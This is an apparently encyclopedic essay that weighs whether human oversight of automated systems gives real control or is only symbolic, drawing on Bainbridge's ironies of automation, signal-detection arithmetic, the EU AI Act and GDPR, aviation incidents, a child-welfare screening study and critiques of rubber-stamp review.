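# Human oversight of automated systems: when it gives real control and when it is only symbolic

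## What overseeing an automated system involves

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person is assigned to watch a machine or program that does a task by itself, and to intervene when it goes wrong. That person is the overseer, though engineers and psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms usually write "operator". Pilots oversee autopilots, plant staff oversee chemical processes, radiologists check the findings of image-reading software, and caseworkers confirm or change what a welfare program has computed. Some researchers consider oversight a real safeguard, some think it mostly reassures, and others think how much it protects people depends on conditions an outsider could check.

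Automation is older and broader than artificial intelligence. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is just as broad and covers both systems that run on fixed rules and those that learn from data. The word "formerly" matters because if people used to do the task by hand, some of them still know how, and much of what follows depends on how long they keep that skill.

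### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, which can fail separately, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars. Monitoring requires knowing when something is wrong, so signs of trouble have to reach the overseer, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires the power to change what happens by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior or withdrawing a system from use. An overseer who rejects or replaces a system's output overrides it.

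In the framework's medical example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist compares the marks with the image (monitoring), judges that one of them is wrong and dangerous to the patient, and changes the report (intervention). The next scans show whether the change was enough, so monitoring and intervention form a loop. The overseer may be the system's ordinary user, as this radiologist is, because the framework describes roles, not people. However, somebody must have assigned the role, so a passer-by who notices smoke coming from a machine has not been overseeing it.

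### When the overseer acts

Three arrangements are common, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the overseer does nothing.

When a person must approve each output, nothing takes effect until they do. If a bank clerk has to sign every automated refusal of credit, for example, an unsigned refusal stays in the queue. When a person watches and may interrupt, the system continues unless they step in, as a test car keeps moving until its safety driver brakes. When a person reviews results afterwards, the outputs have already taken effect, so the reviewer can only repair some of the damage and prevent more. Gaube and colleagues describe a long-term form of this review, called systemic oversight, in which a designer tracks a model's accuracy over many cases and retrains the model when it drifts.

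The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential, since a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This is true of a letter waiting to be sent, but less so of an output that directly triggers action. If officers arrest a suspect because a policing system identified them, an officer who later corrects the match can order a release but cannot undo the arrest.

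Engineers have a finer scale for the same thing. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that reviewed how a computer and a person at the surface might divide the work of controlling undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. The scale has ten "levels of automation". At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The three arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7.

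A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. A car's collision warning system, for example, is highly automated in gathering and analysing information but leaves braking to the driver. The researchers argued that the choice of levels matters because automation changes what people do rather than only reducing their work.

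The levels' usefulness to designers is open to doubt. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. People may also work at a different level from the one in the manual. The clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is at level 5 on paper, but the applicant gets the same result as a fully automatic system would have given. For this reason, the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as fully automatic and arrange oversight accordingly.

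### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later work on oversight starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected.

The designer of an automated system regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks are monitoring the system and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it fails.

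Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new value with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. While the output swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators also take over mostly when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally.

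Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a worry at the time that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over in a hurry starts without it. Later researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

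Bainbridge thought parts of the monitoring job were impossible. Vigilance research had found that people cannot keep paying effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, so they need an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that each decision is right, because the organisation installed the computer to make these decisions better than the operator, taking more into account and working faster. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If human judgement was too poor for the job, it is hard to see what standard the operator should apply.

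The better the automation, the less often operators intervene and the less practice they get. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where managers would find that idea laughable. She added that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, so organisations that train operators to follow instructions also rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions fall short. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole profession that designs work around people, arguing that its training, procedures and automation treat human variability as a liability, though few of them would work without it.

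This is an argument supported by other people's studies and by knowledge of plants, and it does not establish that overseers fail in general. It is strongest when failures are rare, time is short, and the process cannot simply stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and she noted that operators get practice through their normal work where alarms are frequent. She also thought people were impressive problem solvers when not hurried. The argument therefore applies most to someone who watches a system and may interrupt it, especially in something like an aircraft, which has to stay in the air while its crew work out what is wrong. It applies much less to an auditor with a week to read the files. The clerk who approves each output is somewhere in between. The clerk may have enough time, but still has to work out how to check a system that the bank bought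 because it was better at the job.

### Operative and symbolic oversight

The EDPS gives two definitions of oversight that works. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than being a formality or a symbolic gesture. It is "effective" if the involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, or making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS does not define "symbolic".

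A narrower pair of terms, operative and symbolic oversight, is easier to test. Let H₀ be the harm expected from a system without its overseer and H₁ the harm expected with the overseer in place. Oversight is operative if it measurably lowers the number or severity of harmful outcomes (H₁ < H₀). It is symbolic if it exists on paper or on screen but does not change outcomes (H₁ = H₀). Gaube and colleagues also judge effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Unlike the EDPS's list, this test does not treat accountability as a good in itself. An unfair refusal of credit still counts as a harm to the applicant, but a record of who signed it counts only if it leads to fewer unfair refusals.

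The pair allows for H₁ > H₀, which does occur, because overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. Oversight that nobody has measured may or may not be symbolic.

For example, a factory robot arm moves parts inside a cell while a worker at a console watches it and has a red button to stop it.

Suppose the button works. The worker sees a colleague lean into the arm's path and presses the button, and the arm stops before it touches anyone. If colleagues do sometimes lean into its path and the worker usually stops it in time, injuries fall and the oversight is operative. A working button isn't enough by itself, because a worker who is looking elsewhere won't know to press it.

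Suppose someone disconnected the stop button during a repair and forgot about it. The worker may watch perfectly and press the button at the right instant, but the arm keeps moving. The worker can still monitor the arm but can't intervene, so injuries are the same as if nobody were watching. A visitor to the factory would see no difference. If colleagues step closer to the arm because they trust the button, injuries rise above that level (H₁ > H₀), and the factory would be safer without the button.

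In the last version, the button is wired correctly, but the arm crosses the cell in half a second and the worker needs two seconds to see the danger, reach the button and press it. An inspector who tests the button will find that it works, but the oversight is symbolic against a sudden swing of the arm. The same worker and button provide operative oversight against a motor that overheats over ten minutes. Whether oversight is operative or symbolic therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as the arrangement. The remedies also differ. An electrician can reconnect a disconnected button, but for failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

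### Counting catches and mistakes

Several of the terms researchers use when they measure oversight come from signal detection, the study of how people tell a real sign from background noise. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | The share of real faults or wrong outputs that the overseer catches | An inspector finds 8 of 10 cracked parts |
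| False-alarm rate | The share of sound outputs or normal states that the overseer wrongly treats as faulty | The inspector throws out 5 of 100 good parts |
| Prevalence | How often a fault or wrong output occurs among all the cases watched | One part in 100 has a crack |
| Omission error | The overseer fails to act because the system gave no prompt | A nurse leaves a failed pump alone because its alarm stayed silent |
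| Commission error | The overseer acts on a prompt that was wrong | A pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on |

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, because an overseer can get a perfect hit rate by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by approving everything. If one output in 100 is wrong, an overseer who approves everything is also right 99% of the time while catching no errors.

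The share of an overseer's rejections that are warranted depends on how often the system is wrong. In an invented case, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The overseer catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 50 of the 990 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Only 8 of the 58 rejections, or 14%, are warranted. If 200 of the outputs had been wrong, an overseer with the same two rates would have made about 200 rejections, of which 160 were warranted. Colleagues would think the overseer a nuisance in the first case and sharp in the second, even though the overseer's skill was the same.

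The rates connect to the definition of operative oversight by simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of outputs, p the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let s be the share of catches that the overseer manages to turn into a successful intervention, C the harm from a wrong output that goes through, and D the harm from stopping a sound one. Then

harm prevented = N × p × h × s × C

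harm added = N × (1 − p) × f × D

and the oversight is operative if the first quantity is larger. With the disconnected button s is zero, so the hit rate makes no difference. In the invented case, with every catch successful, the overseer prevents 8C and adds 50D. The oversight lowers total harm only if a wrong output does more than about six times the damage of a wrongly rejected one. That is likely for a missed tumour set against a second look at a healthy scan, and much less so for a mislabelled photograph.

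Omission and commission errors describe the part the system's prompts played in a mistake, which the two rates do not. A commission error is easily confused with a false alarm by the overseer because both end in an unnecessary action. The pilot in the table committed the first by trusting a wrong warning, whereas an overseer who raises a false alarm distrusts a correct output. Training that corrects one of these habits could well make the other worse.

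## The case that human oversight is a real safeguard

The main defenders of human oversight are legislators and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Legislators in Europe and elsewhere have written oversight into law as a way to reduce harm, as Ben Green found in a survey of 41 policy documents. Human-factors specialists point to the failures that pilots and other staff handle every day without public notice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe supporters' hope that a person may judge an unusual case better than software does, or bring in ethical considerations that the software lacks. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and cite examples of operators who caught a system's errors, though they call the research as a whole mixed.

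### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems that are regulated products or safety components of them (Annex I), and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III).

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for such systems, so oversight is partly a last layer of protection. The provider must enable the overseer to do five things, which are easiest to picture with a bank clerk who reviews automated refusals of credit:

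- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The clerk might know, for example, that it handles self-employed applicants badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, which means using a system's output as a substitute for one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The Act's wording is simpler and speaks of a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.
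- Interpret the output correctly. A clerk who sees a score of 70 has to know what it is a score of.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and the article covers both. Understanding, awareness and interpretation serve monitoring, while the powers to override and stop the system serve intervention. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match from one of these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration,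 border control and asylum.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

These high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until then, nobody can measure how Article 14 affects outcomes, so the case for it has to rest on evidence from elsewhere.

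### Scores that other people follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that no person takes part in. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the article applies only to decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person consents. According to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to invoke it.

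An organisation might try to escape this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The Court considered a similar situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes it to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

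The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

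The ruling helps defenders of oversight because it separates their position from the claim that any human approval protects people. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with the AI Act's oversight articles, with staff fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

But the Court's test considers how much influence a score has, not whether the human catches its mistakes. Suppose a lender follows the score in 99 cases out of 100. Its staff may have accepted 99 scores without checking them, or they may have checked all 100 carefully and found one error. To tell which happened, someone has to know how many scores were wrong.

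### Failures that never become accidents

The public record makes people look worse than they are, because investigators write up crashes but hardly anyone writes up a flight on which a pilot noticed a bad entry in the navigation computer and corrected it. This is the core of the human-factors defence, and the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) states it most fully for aviation. The working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers studied how crews use the systems that control an aircraft's flight path. It found that very few data sources record pilots overcoming a problem.

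In a line operations safety audit, trained observers watch ordinary flights. The group had results from 9,155 of these flights worldwide. Only one in ten went as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight computer. The audits count as a "threat" anything that can make the operation more complex and may reduce safety margins. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and an equipment malfunction was a threat on 20%. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so.

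The 20% does not mean that one flight in five would have crashed without its pilots. Aircraft carry spare systems, and the group noted that most malfunctions cause neither an accident nor an incident. It also had no flights without pilots to compare against, because airliners always fly with them.

The group also compared 20 major incidents with 26 accidents. Malfunctions were a threat in over half of the incidents but a factor in only 15% of the accidents, or about four. The group described those incidents as cases in which pilots had successfully dealt with the malfunction. That is plausible, but a "major incident" was by definition an event that formal investigators had examined and that did not count as an accident, so the category selects for flights that ended fairly well. The numbers are also small, and the group warned that its percentages do not show how often such problems occur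 across all accidents and incidents.

Individual cases are more convincing evidence of what people can do. In 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power in both engines at low altitude on the approach to Heathrow, which investigators called unprecedented. The crew kept the aircraft under control, so it hit the ground with its wings level. In 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the captain landed on the Hudson River. Investigators judged that this gave the best chance of survival, and the captain could not have got the decision from a checklist. However, these pilots were coping with failed engines, and their skill in an emergency does not show that people are good at noticing when an automated system is wrong.

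The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor, and airlines and trainers worried that manual handling skills were fading, as Bainbridge had predicted for process plants. The report supports the claim that pilots prevent harm, but it also gives reasons to expect less of them as they practice less.

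### Qantas Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72 is a closer test because the automation itself did something dangerous. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its investigation in *In-flight upset* (2011).

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. One of its three units for measuring air data and the aircraft's motion began sending out brief false values, including some for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

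The flight control computers normally averaged the angle from two units, after checking them against the third. If one of the two deviated significantly, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless a unit sent multiple spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the trouble began, one did, and the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down came less than three minutes later.

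After the first pitch-down, the crew brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet and began working through the failure messages. They judged that it might pitch down again, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed there about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The ATSB called their responses "timely and appropriate".

The designers' peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations had not revealed the flaw, which affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours. No designer can write an automatic response to a fault that nobody has imagined, which is a good argument for having a person on board. The crew could see that the aircraft was behaving wrongly even though they could not have known why.

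This incident is weaker evidence that oversight prevented a disaster. The crew could not stop the first pitch-down, which caused most of the harm before anyone could have reacted. The ATSB also thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have led to a worse outcome. The crew did reduce the risk after the first failure by getting injured people to the ground and limiting the time in which the fault could recur. The manufacturer then redesigned the software, which removed the flaw for every other aircraft of the type.

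### Child-welfare screeners and the wrong scores

Pilots are unusual in having simulators, checklists and a second pilot beside them, so a study from an ordinary public office is in some ways better evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as a natural experiment.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to predict whether the children would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, and the screener needed a supervisor's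 approval to reject it.

The county later learned that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had computed some scores from incorrect inputs. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, from before and after the tool was introduced.

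The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They did not follow it blindly either. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two figures would have been the same. The social workers' later findings also support this. Of the investigated reports in this range, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

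The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. In other words, they overrode 34% of all labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. If a mistaken label counts as a fault, 43% is the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is somewhat below 34%, which is only slightly better than chance. These equivalents are rough, because a screener could have a good reason to reject a correctly scored report, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

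The screeners could do this because they had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had recorded it as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably explain the result, but they could not vary them because they were studying past decisions.

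The study was retrospective, but two other limits matter more. First, the "errors" were scores that differed from what the model should have computed, so the study shows that people can compensate for corrupted inputs, but not that they can tell when a correctly computed prediction is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are generally worse than statistical models at forecasting. Second, the screeners made sensible decisions about individual families but seem not to have found the fault, so the tool kept producing wrong scores. Reporting the broken query could have protected all the children affected, not just those whose cases a screener corrected.

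### The objection that these were trained people with their own information

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that it is little guide to how a clerk who sees only a score and a button would perform. The pilots had years of training and could feel the aircraft move, and the screeners had the call, the records and experience from before the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about plants that depended on former manual operators.

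Defenders of oversight have a fair answer to the objection about training. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, trained and authorized to act, so putting an untrained clerk with no power to disagree in that role breaks the rule rather than showing that the rule fails. Many overseers, like the screeners, can also check a case for themselves. A radiologist can look at the scan, and a caseworker can call the family.

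Article 14 is weaker on information, because nothing in it expressly requires that the overseer have evidence that does not come from the system. It mentions tools for interpreting the output, but an explanation of a score may use the same wrong inputs as the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a related possibility about the hotline. If the tool had displayed the inputs behind its score, the screeners might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A bank could therefore train its clerk well and explain every score, yet give the clerk no independent evidence to check the scores against.

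Despite this objection, the evidence here still gives good support to oversight by experienced people who can examine the situation for themselves, but little to oversight by someone who knows only what the system displays.

### The objection that awareness of bias may not reduce it

The EU AI Act's treatment of automation bias is more open to criticism. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the requirement as a duty only to notify overseers, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

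The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and whether anyone holds overseers accountable for their decisions depend mostly on the deployer. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read those duties as covering it, though the text does not settle the matter.

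Enforcement would be hard too. Anyone can make a mistake, so to prove bias a claimant would need to show a pattern over many decisions, and would need to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not adopt the provider's threshold. Without agreement on whether the output was wrong, a claimant cannot show that the overseer was biased in accepting it. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check the time stamps on decisions for signs that the overseer was not paying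 attention.

One proposal is to treat the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a real requirement. Providers would have to use measures that actually make automation bias less likely, and a warning that changes nothing would not comply. The technical standards that accompany the Act would refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the opposite fault of distrusting a system that is right. Otherwise, a provider worried only about automation bias might design a system that encourages people to reject good outputs.

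This is a reasonable way to read the law, but it is an argument about what the Act should require, not evidence that awareness works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. The Act's coverage also has a gap, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category and providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system may be exempt because it is meant only to support a human's assessment, even though that is exactly the situation in which automation bias arises.

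Defenders of human oversight don't have to rest their whole argument on the awareness duty, because the powers to override and stop a system matter whether or not warnings work. To defend the duty itself, they need an experiment in which only some overseers receive the warning and all of them review the same cases, including some with known errors. The warning would have to prevent more harm by helping overseers catch additional errors than it adds by causing additional false alarms.

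## The case that human oversight is mostly symbolic

Critics of human oversight accept that people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, but object to laws that depend on them to do so. They argue that governments and companies assign people to check automated decisions, but people are bad at this, so the decisions improve little. A person's presence still reassures the public and provides someone to blame. Organisations can then adopt flawed systems that would have met more resistance without the promise of human oversight.

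*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the fullest case that human oversight is mostly symbolic. The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others.

### What the policies ask people to do

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. They comprised 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments, including the Allegheny County child-welfare tool. He sorted them into three approaches:

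- Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these also give people an explicit right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that the algorithm advises and a person remains free to disagree. All ten documents about the risk assessments take this approach.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds three ideas in them: the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

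Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

He considers the first approach the weakest. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so a restriction on "solely" automated decisions changes nothing. Elsewhere, an agency can escape the restriction by having someone sign off on each decision. The right to a later review helps only people who know about it, and only after the decision has harmed them.

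Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automatic process that a human rubber-stamps. In one of his examples, police use software to decide which air passengers to search. The software estimates from booking records and social media data how likely a traveller is to belong to some group of criminals, and officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. Officers can in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever would, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the system. He also cites the EU border agency Frontex, which says a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

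This is weak evidence about how officers behave. The 12-second figure is for ordinary border checks, and the claim about leads rests on conversations with people who know the field. Wagner's argument is stronger when he points out, as Green does, that a human rubber stamp exempts a decision from the rules for purely automated ones, though the SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed that gap in the EU.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price blame the way lawmakers think about people and machines. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers have long used to compare what each does better ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Lawmakers fall into the trap when they see that an algorithm lacks something, such as compassion, and add a human to supply it without asking whether the human can do so while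 working with that algorithm. They also rarely specify what the human is for, which might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility or just slow things down. These jobs need different people and different amounts of time. For example, a clerk hired to be kind to applicants may not be good at finding a wrong score.

### Why the checking goes wrong

Bainbridge noted that organisations usually automate a decision because the system does it better than their staff. This makes it hard for staff to improve on the system by overriding it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article on the psychology of oversight, gives the example of a diagnostic program that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the diagnosis is a yes or no and the two make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree in about 26 of 100 cases, with the program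 right in 18 and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrides the program at every disagreement therefore cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%, and one who never overrides it leaves accuracy at 90%. To improve on the program, the doctor has to make more correct overrides than wrong ones, even though the program is right in most of the disagreements.

According to Green, most research finds that people cannot reliably tell an automated system's good recommendations from its bad ones. They reject good recommendations and accept bad ones, and Green gives examples of both errors from criminal justice.

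London police officers trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions erred the other way. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number in detention, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may have a good reason to detain someone a tool would release, but the racial difference is harder to excuse, and it means the judges added a harm of their own.

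Green thinks "meaningful" oversight works little better. Police and judges already had the authority to disagree. In some experiments, explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm made them trust its wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Even people who think a case through may think about it differently once they have seen a score. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk and less to other factors. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly describes how a person can keep the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to.

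This evidence shows that oversight is unreliable, but unreliable oversight may still prevent some harm. Suppose that 20 of every 100 facial recognition matches are correct, and that the officers accept 60 and reject 40. If they accept all 20 correct matches, they also accept 40 wrong ones and reject the other 40. That is a poor result for a police force, but it is operative oversight by the definition used here, because without the officers all 80 wrong matches would have been accepted.

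### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is blamed after an accident. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest person can similarly take the blame for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it. She opens with the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, but her most detailed case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

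Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and the backup pumps started. Then a pressure relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not replace it because someone had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, and the operators could not see the cooling water level directly. They had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

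Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated it criticised the plant's whole way of working, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the plant running.

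The operators at Three Mile Island had real power and used it, so the accident is an awkward example of symbolic oversight. If they had left the pumps alone, the damage would probably have been much smaller. The case does show that people can blame overseers even when others decided what the overseers could see.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the three companies behind the system immediately blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

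These cases show that blame can move to the operator, but they don't show how often it does. Elish chose famous accidents, where journalists look hardest for a culprit.

### Whether a human's presence reassures people

The evidence that human oversight reassures people comes mostly from opinion experiments. In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki (2021) tested whether assuring people that humans are still involved in a decision affects their trust in AI. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, summarises the result as showing that people initially trust a system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. Laux warns that this trust is misplaced, and may harm people, if the oversight does not work.

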